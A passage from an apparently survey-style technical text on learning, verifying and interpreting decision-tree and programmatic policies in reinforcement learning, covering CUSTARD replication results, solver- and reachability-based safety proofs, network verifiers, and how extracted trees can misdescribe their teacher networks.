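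Earlier experiments by the same researchers, reported in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023), suggest another cause. They used seven classification tasks, each with 16 data points that a tree of depth 2 can classify perfectly. Hidden information does no harm in these tasks either, but asymmetric methods with neural networks did not reliably find the best tree. A version that stored the policy in a table and computed all values exactly did find it reliably. When a network replaced the policy table, training settled on a worse policy after a few iterations. When a network estimated the Q-values instead, some runs found the best tree but many did not.

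Neural networks can therefore fail at this problem for a reason unrelated to hidden state. A question can raise reward only once the agent has learned to respond differently to the two answers. Until then, it lowers reward, so training makes questions less likely. The policy gradient also scales each update by the action's current probability. A question with a probability of 0.01 gets an update one-fiftieth as large as it would at 0.5, so its probability rises slowly even after the question becomes useful. Errors in the estimated Q-values can then keep it from rising at all, leaving a tree with a single leaf. The 2023 work reduces this problem by removing the scaling and adding up the advantage estimates from all previous rounds. It proves that this method approaches the best tree on classification tasks, but leaves tasks where actions affect later states as an open problem.

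One of CUSTARD's successes in 2021 fits this account. In PotholeWorld, a car drives 50 units along a three-lane road. The first lane is safe but gives 10% less reward per unit, and the other two contain potholes that each subtract 5 points. Each step moves the car forward by a random distance. Because the choice of lane doesn't affect that distance, learning a tree amounts to classifying positions by their best lane. With trees of fixed depth, CUSTARD achieved higher returns than VIPER because it used the safe lane wherever the tree was too small to describe the potholes, while VIPER still trained its trees to copy the teacher's lane changes. Even here, the version of CUSTARD based on PPO produced trees with an average depth of about 1 and a return of 45.4, roughly the return from always staying in the safe lane.

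The results from PrereqWorld are harder to reconcile with the idea that hidden state prevents learning. In this task, the agent makes an item out of other items, so its actions determine what it can make next. Topin and colleagues report that the best version of CUSTARD reached the optimal return of −4 in all 50 trials, with trees of average depth 3.9. VIPER reached the same return with trees of depth 5.7 to 6.0. Kohler and colleagues did not repeat this experiment.

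### The cart-pole replication

In 2021, CUSTARD also did about as well as VIPER on cart-pole, with trees of depth at most 2. Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce this result and found a large gap. The table compares the average returns, out of a maximum of 200:

| Method | Reported in 2021 | Replication, original settings | Replication, best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTARD with a deep Q-network | 198.7 | 24 | 53 |
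| CUSTARD with PPO | 199.3 | 119 | 139 |

In the replication, a typical tree from imitation scored 185 and the best scored 200. Imitation produced nearly the same tree from every random seed, while CUSTARD's results varied widely. CUSTARD's best trees scored 160 with a deep Q-network and 175 with PPO, but its most common trees either pushed in one direction or repeated the same question forever. With access to the state, PPO quickly learned to balance the pole for all 200 steps, which again suggests that hidden information causes much of the difficulty.

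Differences in training may explain some of the gap. According to the appendix to *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, the original deep Q-network trained for a million episodes, whereas the replication used a million steps. An episode can last up to 200 steps, so the original network probably trained on far more steps. The replication's deep Q-networks also struggled on ordinary cart-pole. PPO's result is harder to dismiss because the replication trained it for 4 million steps, and the original used at most 3.2 million.

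The two studies may also have limited the depth of the trees differently. Kohler and colleagues either ended the run or subtracted a point when the agent asked too many questions. Topin and colleagues describe making further questions unavailable at the limit, so the agent cannot keep asking forever. Kohler and colleagues did not try this. They also did not test the version of CUSTARD that stores past experience in a nearest-neighbour table, which scored 200 in 2021. Their replication appears in supplementary material that may not have been peer reviewed. It is good evidence that CUSTARD is fragile, but it does not settle whether the original results were wrong.

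### What fixing the structure costs

Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on imitation or on trees whose structure is fixed before training. Their results therefore do not count against methods such as SYMPOL. A SYMPOL tree receives the complete state and applies all its tests within a single step. Its tests are parameters that the gradient adjusts, so the agent cannot learn to avoid testing the state.

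Some of the difficulty remains even once the tests are fixed, because all states in a leaf must share an action, and the best action for one leaf can depend on what the tree does in the others. This is a smaller version of the same hidden-state problem. SYMPOL's critic sees the full state, much like CUSTARD's second Q-function, but SYMPOL still needs measures to keep training stable. *SPOT* (2025), a paper on optimising tree policies, observes that gradient methods of this kind often perform decently but cannot guarantee the best tree.

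Fixing the structure means choosing a size without knowing what the task requires. A tree that is too small cannot represent a good policy, while one that is too large needs pruning afterwards, and the training objective does not favor smaller trees. A full tree also wastes nodes when the policy is lopsided. A chain of ten tests, each with a leaf on one side, needs ten internal nodes, but a full tree deep enough to contain it has 1,023.

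In a fast simulator, a user can choose a depth by training SYMPOL at every depth from 1 to 7 and comparing the returns. At about 29 seconds per run, this takes less than four minutes with one seed per depth. On a physical machine, seven training runs could be impractical. DTPO partly avoids the choice of depth because it refits the whole tree in every round, although Kohler and colleagues group it with the fixed-structure methods.

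CUSTARD also requires the user to pick ζ in advance, without knowing what size of tree it will produce, and to list the thresholds the agent may ask about. In cart-pole, the first question about a feature could use only three thresholds, spaced evenly across the feature's range. When Topin and colleagues widened the assumed ranges, the trees became deeper.

The four-cell grid may exaggerate the difficulty because, unusually, the agent stays in the goal cell forever. Most of its experience therefore comes from the one place where questions are useless. If the task ended at the goal, more of the agent's experience would come from cells where questions matter. The failures on cart-pole, which has no such cell, suggest that the problem is not limited to this grid, but they also involve errors from neural networks.

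The successes on the grid may not carry over to larger tasks either. The asymmetric methods that found the optimal tree in every run used a table with a value for each combination of state and ranges. With d features, p thresholds per feature and at most M questions in a row, the number of possible sets of ranges can reach (2pd)ᴹ, as Kohler and colleagues calculated in 2023. For cart-pole with three thresholds and two questions, that is at most 576. With ten thresholds and five questions, it can reach about 3.3 billion, which is too many for a table because training has to visit each entry several times. A neural network would have to replace the table, and networks did not reliably find the best tree even on 16 data points.

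## What can be proved about a symbolic policy, and at what cost in return?

Test runs cover only some of the situations an agent can meet. Verification aims to prove that a policy has a stated property in every state of a given set, for example that it never drops the pole from any of cart-pole's usual starting positions. Bastani and colleagues extracted trees in 2018 mainly to make them easier to verify. The same verification methods work on directly learned trees, because a proof needs only the finished policy and, for most properties, a model of the task.

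### From a tree to inequalities

An axis-aligned tree divides the state space into boxes, one for each leaf, and takes the same action everywhere in a box. With the action fixed, the next state depends only on the task's dynamics. If the dynamics are linear, or linear in pieces, one step of the policy and task together can be described by a list of statements such as "if the state is in this box, the next state is this weighted sum of the current features". Repeating the list for a given number of time steps describes every possible run of that length.

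To prove a property, one adds the claim that the property fails and passes all the logical and arithmetic constraints to a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying them. Any solution is a counterexample, a specific run that breaks the property. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many starting states.

Bastani and colleagues applied this to their toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a frictionless screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom edge. The proof has to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always comes back there within 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1, so 40 steps is enough time for it to fall 20 units and climb back. The same guarantee applies again each time the ball comes back, so the paddle never misses, even in a game far longer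 than the 250 steps used to measure return.

The extracted tree had 31 nodes and a perfect return in test games, but the solver, Z3, found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two ways to fix this. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in the states where the tree went wrong. The other was to lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game rather than the policy. With either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each check took just under five seconds.

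The teacher network did not miss the ball in this counterexample, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it would miss in others. A proof about an extracted tree does not apply to its teacher unless the tree reproduces the network exactly, as in the ReLU translations described earlier. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes two ways to verify such a tree. One gives the solver all the time steps at once. The other works through a few steps at a time and passes on a set that contains every state reached so far, which is often more tractable but lets approximation errors build up.

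### Stability and robustness

A policy is stable if, from any state close enough to the target, the system settles at the target. This is a stronger property than keeping the pole from falling in cart-pole, which a policy can do while the cart wobbles indefinitely. The standard proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and always decreasing as the system moves, like energy in a system with friction. For example, if a controller makes a quantity s shrink at the rate ds/dt = −0.5s, then V = s² is a Lyapunov function, because its rate of change is 2s × (−0.5s) = −s².

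Neither the cart-pole network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, although both had perfect returns. Bastani and colleagues therefore replaced the network as the teacher with an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a control-theory method with stability guarantees near the target. From it they extracted a tree with one test and a linear formula in each of its two leaves. In 3.9 seconds, they computed a region of stability for this tree that includes every state in which all four features are within 0.03 of the target. An exhaustive search of the state space had covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the region's volume after more than ten minutes.

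The tree structure contributes little to this proof because the policy uses only one leaf close to the target, so the argument is about that leaf's linear formula. The state also has to stay inside the leaf's box on its way to the target. The paper takes the overlap between the box and the region where the formula is stable, but starting in that overlap does not guarantee that the state stays in the box. A safer choice is a region bounded by a constant value of V that fits entirely inside the box.

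Robustness is easier to check because it requires no model of the task. At a given state, it is measured by the smallest ε for which changing each feature by at most ε can change the policy's action. In an axis-aligned tree, ε can be computed by finding the nearest box with a different action. If a mountain-car tree tests only whether v ≤ 0 and the velocity is 0.02, then ε is 0.02.

This calculation took just under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states for the 769-node tree that plays Atari Pong, and ε ranged from 0.5 to 2.8. Bastani and colleagues also trained a neural policy on the same features and checked it with Reluplex, a leading network verifier at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth, even though it only had to find ε to within 0.1. Larger trees also take longer to check, and the 7,967-node tree from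 DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

Robustness is a weak property, since a policy that always makes the same bad move is perfectly robust. Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the Atari tree wins because they had no equations for the game's dynamics. Their proofs also assume symbolic inputs, such as the positions and speeds of objects, so they do not cover errors made by a vision system that supplies those inputs.

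### Proofs over longer runs

The 2018 safety proof for cart-pole had two further limits. It covered only the first ten steps, or 0.2 seconds of a four-second, 200-step run. It also replaced the true dynamics with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to complete the proof.

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) checked both extracted and directly learned trees over 200 steps. Its verifier uses reachability analysis, which begins with all possible starting states and computes, for each step, a set containing every state the agent could be in.

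In mountain car, the car starts at rest with x between −0.6 and −0.4. Suppose the tree pushes fully left if v ≤ 0 and fully right otherwise. The first push is always to the left, because v starts at 0. After one step, the possible states lie in a box with v between −0.0024 and −0.0009 and x between −0.6024 and −0.4009. Every velocity in this box is negative, so the next push is also to the left. When a later box contains both positive and negative velocities, the verifier splits it at v = 0 and follows the two pieces separately.

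The box after the first step is slightly too large. It includes a car at x = −0.6 with a velocity of −0.0024, although a car that starts near −0.6 has a velocity of only about −0.0009 after one step. The extra states cannot make a safety proof wrong, because a property that holds in the larger set also holds in the smaller one, but they can cause false alarms. For mountain car, König and colleagues therefore used zonotopes, symmetric shapes whose slanted sides preserve the relationship between position and velocity.

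Cutting makes long proofs computationally demanding. Even with only two leaves, the number of pieces can double at each step, reaching about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ after 200 steps. The verifier discards duplicates and pieces that lie inside others, but on cart-pole it still often runs out of memory.

König and colleagues selected three VIPER trees and three SYMPOL trees with cart-pole returns of at least 490 out of 500. The verifier proved all six safe for ten steps and none for 200. It could prove one tree safe for only 27 steps. Some of these verdicts may be false alarms, but with one VIPER tree, 12 of 100 million sampled starting states did lead to a failure before step 200. A test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start. The researchers found real failures in 20 of the 21 trees they had extracted, which included trees with low returns.

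The reward in cart-pole fully reflects the safety requirement, because the agent earns a point for each step until it fails. An average over test runs can still hide rare failures. Three selected trees each from extraction and direct learning are too few to show which method produces safer policies.

### Using counterexamples for training

VESPA also uses the verifier's counterexamples to improve a tree. It traces each one back to earlier states, from which the agent might still avoid the failure, and starts half of the new training runs there. SYMPOL's training method then adjusts the tree, and the verifier checks it again. As a control, König and colleagues ran the same procedure with ordinary starting states:

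| Task and measure | Before | With counterexamples | With ordinary starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

A full proof for mountain car means that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Much of the improvement came from further training and from rejecting trees that verified less well, since the control group also did well. The counterexamples added seven full proofs on mountain car and sped up progress on cart-pole, where two rounds with them achieved about as much as ten rounds without them.

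Obtaining the proofs did not reduce the return on mountain car, where the additional training also led more cars to reach the goal. On cart-pole, the average return fell by 73 points, but the median was still 492, so a minority of runs account for most of the loss. König and colleagues suspect that the trees got worse at balancing after step 200, because the additional training covered only the first 200 steps while the return counts 500. No cart-pole tree had a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples ended when the verifier ran out of memory. A typical check took three minutes on a data-centre graphics processor.

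To avoid losing the network's return, a designer can keep the network and add a shield that overrides unsafe actions while the system runs. König and colleagues note that the proof then has to cover the shield, and that the shield must remain in place after deployment.

### Between decisions

All the safety proofs described so far cover the state only at the moments when the policy acts, so a drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two decisions. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method that directly rules this out for tree policies. Between decisions, the method encloses the system's whole path in polynomials with an error margin. At each decision, it splits the enclosed set along the tree's thresholds.

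One example tree from Schilling and colleagues balances a pole with two tests. It pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014. Otherwise, it pushes left if the angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right if not. When the angular velocity is 0, a tiny change in the angle around −0.014 switches the action from full left to full right, so two almost identical states can quickly move apart. This can make a tree harder to verify than a network. Verifiers for network-controlled systems benefit when similar states get similar actions, as they usually do with networks, and Schilling and colleagues argue that these tools therefore do not carry over to trees.

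Schilling and colleagues also prove that the general verification problem is hard even when the dynamics are very simple. With unlimited time, it is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. With a fixed number of decisions, it is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for problems of this kind can need exponential time in the worst case. Particular policies may still be easy to verify. If the set of reachable states stops growing, the proof extends to unlimited time, as it did for some of their benchmarks. The proof for toy Pong also extended to unlimited time, because the ball regularly returns to the upper half of the screen.

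A policy can also be verifiable without being readable. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) verifies policies that combine the outputs of many trees, so a reader would have to combine all the trees to predict a single action. The method groups states by which conditions from a list they satisfy, then uses a solver built for tree ensembles to work out which groups the policy can reach.

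### What network verifiers can do now

The argument in 2018 that trees are far easier to verify than networks depended on the network verifiers of the time, which have changed considerably since. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, rank 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. It computes upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output, using graphics processors for speed. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases, for example one where a ReLU neuron is on and one where it is off, and tightens the bounds in each. In effect, it builds only the branches of the network's equivalent tree that are necessary for the proof.

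The competition's benchmarks include ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, and VGG-16, an image classifier far larger than most control policies. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer and loses 150 for each incorrect one. The time limits for a benchmark's questions total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

Success in this competition does not directly yield safety proofs for control. A typical question is whether the output from a single use of the network meets a condition for every input in some region. A proof about 200 steps of cart-pole has to apply the policy 200 times and include the physics between steps. The competition's older specification format could not express properties that use the same network more than once. A more expressive version came out in 2026.

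Mountain car allows a rough comparison of trees and neural networks on a control task. König and colleagues cite two earlier proofs for it, one by Schilling and colleagues for a tree and one from 2022 for a network. These proofs covered only 15–30% of the starting positions that VESPA covers. The tree therefore had no obvious advantage then, although VESPA's later full proofs are for trees. Reluplex's times are no longer a good measure of the gap between trees and networks. A better test would be to run current verifiers on a tree and a network that control the same task for the same number of steps.

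### Readability, return and verification time

Kohler and colleagues' 2025 work on distilled programs raised another objection to the 2018 comparison. Bastani and colleagues verified trees and networks with different software, which may partly explain the difference in speed. To compare policy classes on equal terms without the expense of user studies, Kohler and colleagues used the roughly 40,000 trees, linear policies and small networks described earlier, which belong to 15 classes of different types and sizes. About 35,000 were for classic control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games.

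Each policy's readability was measured in two ways. The time it takes to compute an action is a proxy for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. The two can differ greatly for a tree, because each decision follows only one path. A full tree of depth 7 has 127 tests but uses seven of them per decision, whereas a small neural network generally uses every weight.

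To make these measurements comparable, Kohler and colleagues first "unfolded" every policy into plain Python that carries out one operation at a time. One linear policy for mountain car, for instance, normally appears in code as a single call to a prediction function. Unfolded, it computes three scores, one for each action, of which the first is

0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575,

and takes the action with the highest score. Without unfolding, policies of the same class scored nearly the same whatever their size, which contradicts user studies in which people rated models of different sizes differently. With unfolding, the measurements led to conclusions similar to those of user studies. No people took part in the evaluation itself, however, and unfolding can make a short program with a loop look long.

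Whether a readable policy exists for a task with many state features and actions depends on the task. In the experiments, simple students solved Pong but not Seaquest. A more readable policy does not necessarily get a lower return, and sometimes it got a higher one, but no policy class offered the best balance of readability and return across all tasks. Evidence from Atari is much thinner than from classic control, because only about 1% of the students played Atari games.

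The third question was whether readable policies can be verified efficiently. Kohler and colleagues measured verification times only for ReLU networks. Their experiment can show how verification time varies with network size, but not whether a tree would be faster to verify.

### When a small policy loses nothing

For one family of tasks, there is a proof that a tree of small depth can be optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent that moves one unit at a time towards a goal, around k rectangular obstacles in d dimensions. They prove that some optimal policy is an oblique tree of depth

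O(log k + 2ᵈ).

In two dimensions, the construction extends every edge of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze and adds a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the maze into rectangles, each either completely free or completely blocked. Inside a free rectangle, all routes between the same two points have the same length if they never double back. One can therefore reroute any shortest path through rectangle corners without making it longer. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the distance from each corner to the goal.

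The tree first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of vertical lines and then the list of horizontal ones. It then chooses the best of at most four corners. Suppose a rectangle runs from x = 2 to x = 6, and its two lower corners are 10 and 7 steps from the goal. Going by way of the left corner is at least as short if

(x − 2) + 10 ≤ (6 − x) + 7,

or x ≤ 2.5. The vertical distance cancels out because it is the same for both corners. Comparing corners at different heights gives tests that combine x and y, which is why the tree has to be oblique.

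With 1,000 obstacles, there are up to 2,001 lines in each direction, so finding the rectangle takes about 22 tests and choosing the corner takes three more. But the lines can create about four million rectangles, and the tree needs at least one leaf for nearly every free one. A person could follow a single decision but not read the whole tree. Kohler and colleagues question the paper's claim for a similar reason, arguing that being a tree does not necessarily make a policy interpretable. The number of corners also grows with the number of dimensions, from four for a rectangle to 1,024 for its ten-dimensional equivalent.

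The theorem shows that a suitable tree exists and how to build one from a complete map, but not that reinforcement learning would find it. Mazes usually have many optimal policies, and the construction uses one chosen to suit a tree. A network may learn a different policy, so imitating it could miss the suitable tree, as on the four-cell grid.

Mansour and colleagues' theorem allows for moves that sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, provided the probability of failure is the same everywhere. They leave other kinds of noise as an open problem. Frozen Lake falls outside the theorem because its floor is slippery, and even the best trees of depth 3 lost a little return there.

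A small gain in return can require a much larger tree. In Atari Pong, VIPER needed a tree of only 31 nodes to draw level with the opponent, but going from 20 points to the maximum of 21 took six times as many nodes. Each added leaf is another box that a verifier may have to check. Bastani and colleagues reported no proof about their half-cheetah tree, which had nearly ten thousand nodes.

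## What a symbolic policy reveals about a network, and how it fares in new conditions

Anything a person learns by reading an extracted tree, like any proof about it, applies to the tree and not automatically to its teacher network. How much this matters depends on what the tree is for. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) and *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) both describe two aims: explaining a network by distilling it into a simpler surrogate, and giving the agent a readable policy in the first place.

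Extraction and direct learning can both produce a symbolic policy to deploy. The user can judge that policy by its return, so it doesn't need to agree with a network. Only extraction can help explain a network. A tree that SYMPOL learns from reward may solve the same task as the network, but its rules have no connection to the network's behaviour. An extracted tree is derived from that behaviour, and its fidelity measures how closely it matches the network in the states where someone checked.

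### Good students that describe their teachers badly

On the four-cell grid, the optimal tree agreed with the left-going teacher on two steps in 100 and lost no return, so a student can perform well and still describe its teacher poorly. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a physical example, in which a network balances a pole with small, continuous adjustments of force. The tree fitted to the network has only the fixed forces in its leaves, so it switches abruptly and rapidly between them. The two controllers' forces are strongly correlated, but the tree would mislead an engineer who used it to find out how much wear the network causes.

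A student policy that outperforms its teacher must act differently in some states. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a surrogate tree outperformed the original network, and 30 people tried to predict the tree's actions in Ms. Pac-Man. Their accuracy measures how well they understood the tree, but not how well they could predict the network. The same limit applies to INTERPRETER's user study, in which 19 machine-learning practitioners rated INTERPRETER's Pong program above those of three other methods for explainability, interpretability and trust.

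Even the most prominent rule in a tree can be hard to interpret as a fact about the network. The first test in Dmitruka and Freivalds' power-grid tree checks which busbar grid element 8 is connected to. The fitting algorithm chose this test because it separates the network's actions well, but another feature that varies with element 8 might have separated them almost as well. The test's position therefore doesn't show that the network uses element 8 first.

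VIPER's weights can make this problem worse, because the tree may leave out network behaviors that reduced return only slightly during training. Omitting them is sensible if the tree will replace the network. But someone trying to understand the network may need to know about them, because they may become harmful when conditions change.

### Perfect agreement, wrong explanation

Suppose an agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a 5 × 5 grid, and during training the goal is always in the top-right corner. The trained network goes right until it reaches the goal's column, then goes up. Here are two possible students:

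- Student A goes up to the top row, then right.
- Student B goes right to the wall, then up.

Students A and B both reach the goal in eight steps, as the network does, so all three policies earn the same return. Student A matches the network's action in only four of the eight states on the network's path. Student B matches it in all eight, so Student B's fidelity is 100%.

If the goal moves to the centre of the grid, the network turns upwards in the third column and reaches it in four steps. Student B passes below the goal and ends up in the top-right corner. Its rule doesn't mention the goal, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the network simply heads for the corner.

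A different network might have learned to head for the corner. Its training runs would look the same as the first network's, and extraction could produce the same student from both. DAgger would not help, because Student B makes no mistakes that would take it to new states.

Testing both networks on one well-chosen state is enough to distinguish them. When the goal is in the centre and the agent is directly below it on the bottom row, the first network moves the agent up and the second moves it right. A researcher who has the network can run this test at any time, even if no run ever reaches that state. Choosing which states to test is difficult, because the researcher has to suspect that the goal's position matters before moving it.

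### A teacher whose rule is known

In 2024, Kohler and colleagues extracted a program from a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a simulator. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. The program chose the same action as the expert every time.

Its tests, however, compare the nitrogen level with the crop's biomass, its grain weight, its growth and the number of days since planting. A reader would think that the expert's decisions depend on the state of the crop, when they depend only on the date. In the simulator, these quantities presumably change in a regular way over the season, so they can stand in for dates. They also shorten the program to five tests, whereas picking out three single days by date alone would take six.

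Kohler and colleagues present the program as an interpretation of the expert's policy, and an agricultural researcher confirmed that the features it uses make agronomic sense. But an explanation can make sense and still be wrong. The error can be detected here because the true rule is known, which is usually not the case for a network.

### The tree that followed the wall

Marton and colleagues describe a case where reading a policy exposed a flaw. In DistShift, the grid world with lava, the goal is always in the top-right corner and the lava stays in the same place throughout training. SYMPOL's tree takes as input a 3 × 3 area around the agent, and each of its tests checks whether a certain object is on a certain square.

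The tree solved the task, but its rules showed that it had not learned to look for the goal. They kept the agent moving along the wall and stopped it from stepping into lava, but the tree had no rule for getting around it. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns useful skills but pursues an unintended goal that happened to earn the same reward in training.

When Marton and colleagues moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree's rules had suggested it would. They then retrained SYMPOL on layouts that changed from run to run. The new tree's rules identify the goal and move the agent into it, and the agent solved the changed layouts.

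This case is evidence only about the tree, because SYMPOL has no teacher. Marton and colleagues also ran neural policies and report that they failed too when the layout changed. But the tree's rules do not show that the networks followed the wall, since they could have failed for another reason, such as having memorised the route.

Marton and colleagues consider extracted trees less reliable for such a check because extraction often loses information. On this task, however, extraction did not lower the return: the extracted trees averaged 0.952 and 0.954, compared with 0.951 for the network and 0.939 for SYMPOL. An extracted tree might have revealed a similar flaw and suggested a specific test to run on the network. That test would still be necessary, because policies with equal returns can choose different actions.

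### Editing INTERPRETER's programs

Kohler and colleagues corrected unwanted behaviour by editing the extracted program. In Seaquest, the player commands a submarine and, according to the game's manual, aims to rescue divers. Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards killing enemies but not rescuing the divers the submarine has picked up. Neither the network nor the extracted program brought the divers to the surface.

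A one-line rule at the start of the program fixed this by making the submarine go up whenever it has picked up a diver. Without retraining, the share of runs in which the agent saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. Saving one diver is a modest standard, since the game's goal is to save as many as possible.

The Seaquest program did help reveal that the network neglected the divers. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the divers were not among the program's most important features, then watched the agents play and saw them fighting sharks instead. In Kangaroo, where the aim is to climb up and rescue a young kangaroo, they saw the agents fighting monkeys. In both games, researchers could use the program to decide what to look for and confirm it by watching the network play. The flaw was in the reward, so a policy learned directly from the same reward would probably have neglected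 the divers too.

Other parts of the Seaquest program are much less informative. One test subtracts a submarine's vertical position from the player's horizontal position and compares the result with 0.13. This comparison has no obvious meaning in the game, so treating it as part of the network's strategy would be risky.

The Pong edit fixed a hidden dependence on the opponent. One of the program's six conditions tested the height of the opponent's paddle, although the player needs to know where the ball is. The opponent follows the ball so closely that the two heights are 99.9% correlated. The program performed worse in LazyEnemy, a modified game in which the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's height in that condition prevented the drop and left performance on the original game unchanged.

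This edit is evidence only about the program. When two features are almost interchangeable, a tree-fitting algorithm can choose either one, regardless of which the network uses. Finding out whether the network relied on the opponent would require running it in LazyEnemy. Quentin Delfosse and others earlier ran this test on other policies and found that many of them failed. Editing the program also does not change the network's behaviour, so anyone who still uses the network has to fix it separately.

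### Networks with a more cautious reward

DistShift and LazyEnemy both changed the conditions after training. Researchers have often claimed that programs cope with such changes better than networks. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* revisits the evidence and finds that much of this advantage comes from how earlier studies trained the networks.

The first test was the racing simulator TORCS. In the 2018 experiments, NDPS's programs completed laps on four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on all four. The new experiments kept the networks and changed the reward. Let V be the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. While the car is moving forward along the track, the reward is

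V(β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

The original reward has β = 1, and the more cautious version has β = 0.5. On the centre line, extra speed increases the original reward until the car points 45° away from the track's direction. With β = 0.5, extra speed starts to reduce the reward at about 27°. When the car points straight ahead, the lower β also makes extra speed start to reduce the reward at half the original distance from the centre.

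With the cautious reward, 13 of 30 networks learned to finish the easier training track. Of those 13, ten also finished one new track and nine finished the other. On the harder training track, Aalborg, only four of 15 networks learned to finish, but all four also drove on both new tracks. They lapped Aalborg in 2:24, faster than the 2:38 of NDPS's program, so driving more slowly than the program does not explain why they generalised.

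The programs still have some practical advantage, because they generalised without a change to the reward and most of the networks never learned to finish their training track. Four successes out of four is also a small sample. But the crashes in the original experiments do not reflect a fixed limit of neural policies.

### Networks with the program's sensors

The second test used Karel, a simulated robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Earlier experiments had compared neural policies with programs from LEAPS, a direct method that searches for the program with the highest return. The LEAPS programs could only check whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were clear, and whether there was a marker, but one of the networks saw the entire grid.

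The new network got the same short list of sensor readings as the programs, plus its own last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have exactly the same readings as one going down. All the policies trained on grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12. These were their average returns on grids of 100 × 100, where the maximum is 1:

| Task | LEAPS program | Network that sees the whole grid | Network with the program's sensors and its last action |
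|---|---|---|---|
| StairClimber | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Maze | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| TopOff | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.45 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvester | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

With the same sensors, the networks matched the programs on two tasks and did far better on two others. Both failed on Harvester. Local sensors make it natural to learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. But a more complex network with built-in memory also had local sensors and averaged at most 0.37 on the large grids, so the sensors were not sufficient by themselves. The simpler network was probably easier to train.

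In the third task, a car has to leave a parking space, and the test spaces are tighter than the training spaces. The programs solved 26% of the training cases and 16% of the test cases, while the networks solved 86% and 18%. The programs' success rate fell less, but the networks still solved slightly more test cases.

Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* treats this as some evidence in favour of programs. The evidence is weak, because even if networks were as likely as programs to solve all 100 cases, there would be about a one-in-three chance that none of the 15 did.

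### Tasks that need an algorithm

The same work proposes new benchmarks in which the policy has to use a data structure that is hard for networks to learn, such as a stack or a queue. Its example, SparseMaze, has wide corridors and few walls. The agent often has no wall to follow, so it must remember where it has been to find the shortest path.

A network with memory scored an average of 0.09 on the 20 × 20 training mazes and 0.11 on 100 × 100 mazes. FunSearch, in which a language model writes candidate programs and an evolutionary process keeps the better ones, produced a program for breadth-first search after 21 rounds. This standard algorithm explores outward from the start and uses a queue to track which squares to visit next. The program scored 1.00 at both sizes.

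This comparison has the same kind of problem that the work criticises in earlier studies. The proposed task assumes that the agent can sense only nearby squares, but the FunSearch program reads the location of the goal and every wall, then plans the whole route before the agent moves. The result still shows that a program can contain an algorithm that works on grids of any size. A fair test of whether networks can match the program would give both policies the same information.

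### DoorKey and the choice of features

Garrido-Merchán ran a cleaner test of what makes an extracted policy work in new conditions. The test used fifteen networks trained on an 8 × 8 grid in DoorKey, the key-and-door task from the MiniGrid collection. Garrido-Merchán extracted five students from each network and ran them on other grid sizes without further training.

Three students used relational features, which describe where things are relative to the agent, such as whether it is facing the key. One of these was a list of logic rules in Prolog, and the other two were trees from CART and VIPER. The remaining two students were also CART and VIPER trees, but they used the row and column numbers of the agent and the objects. These are typical returns over the 15 networks:

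| Policy | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 (training) | 16 × 16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
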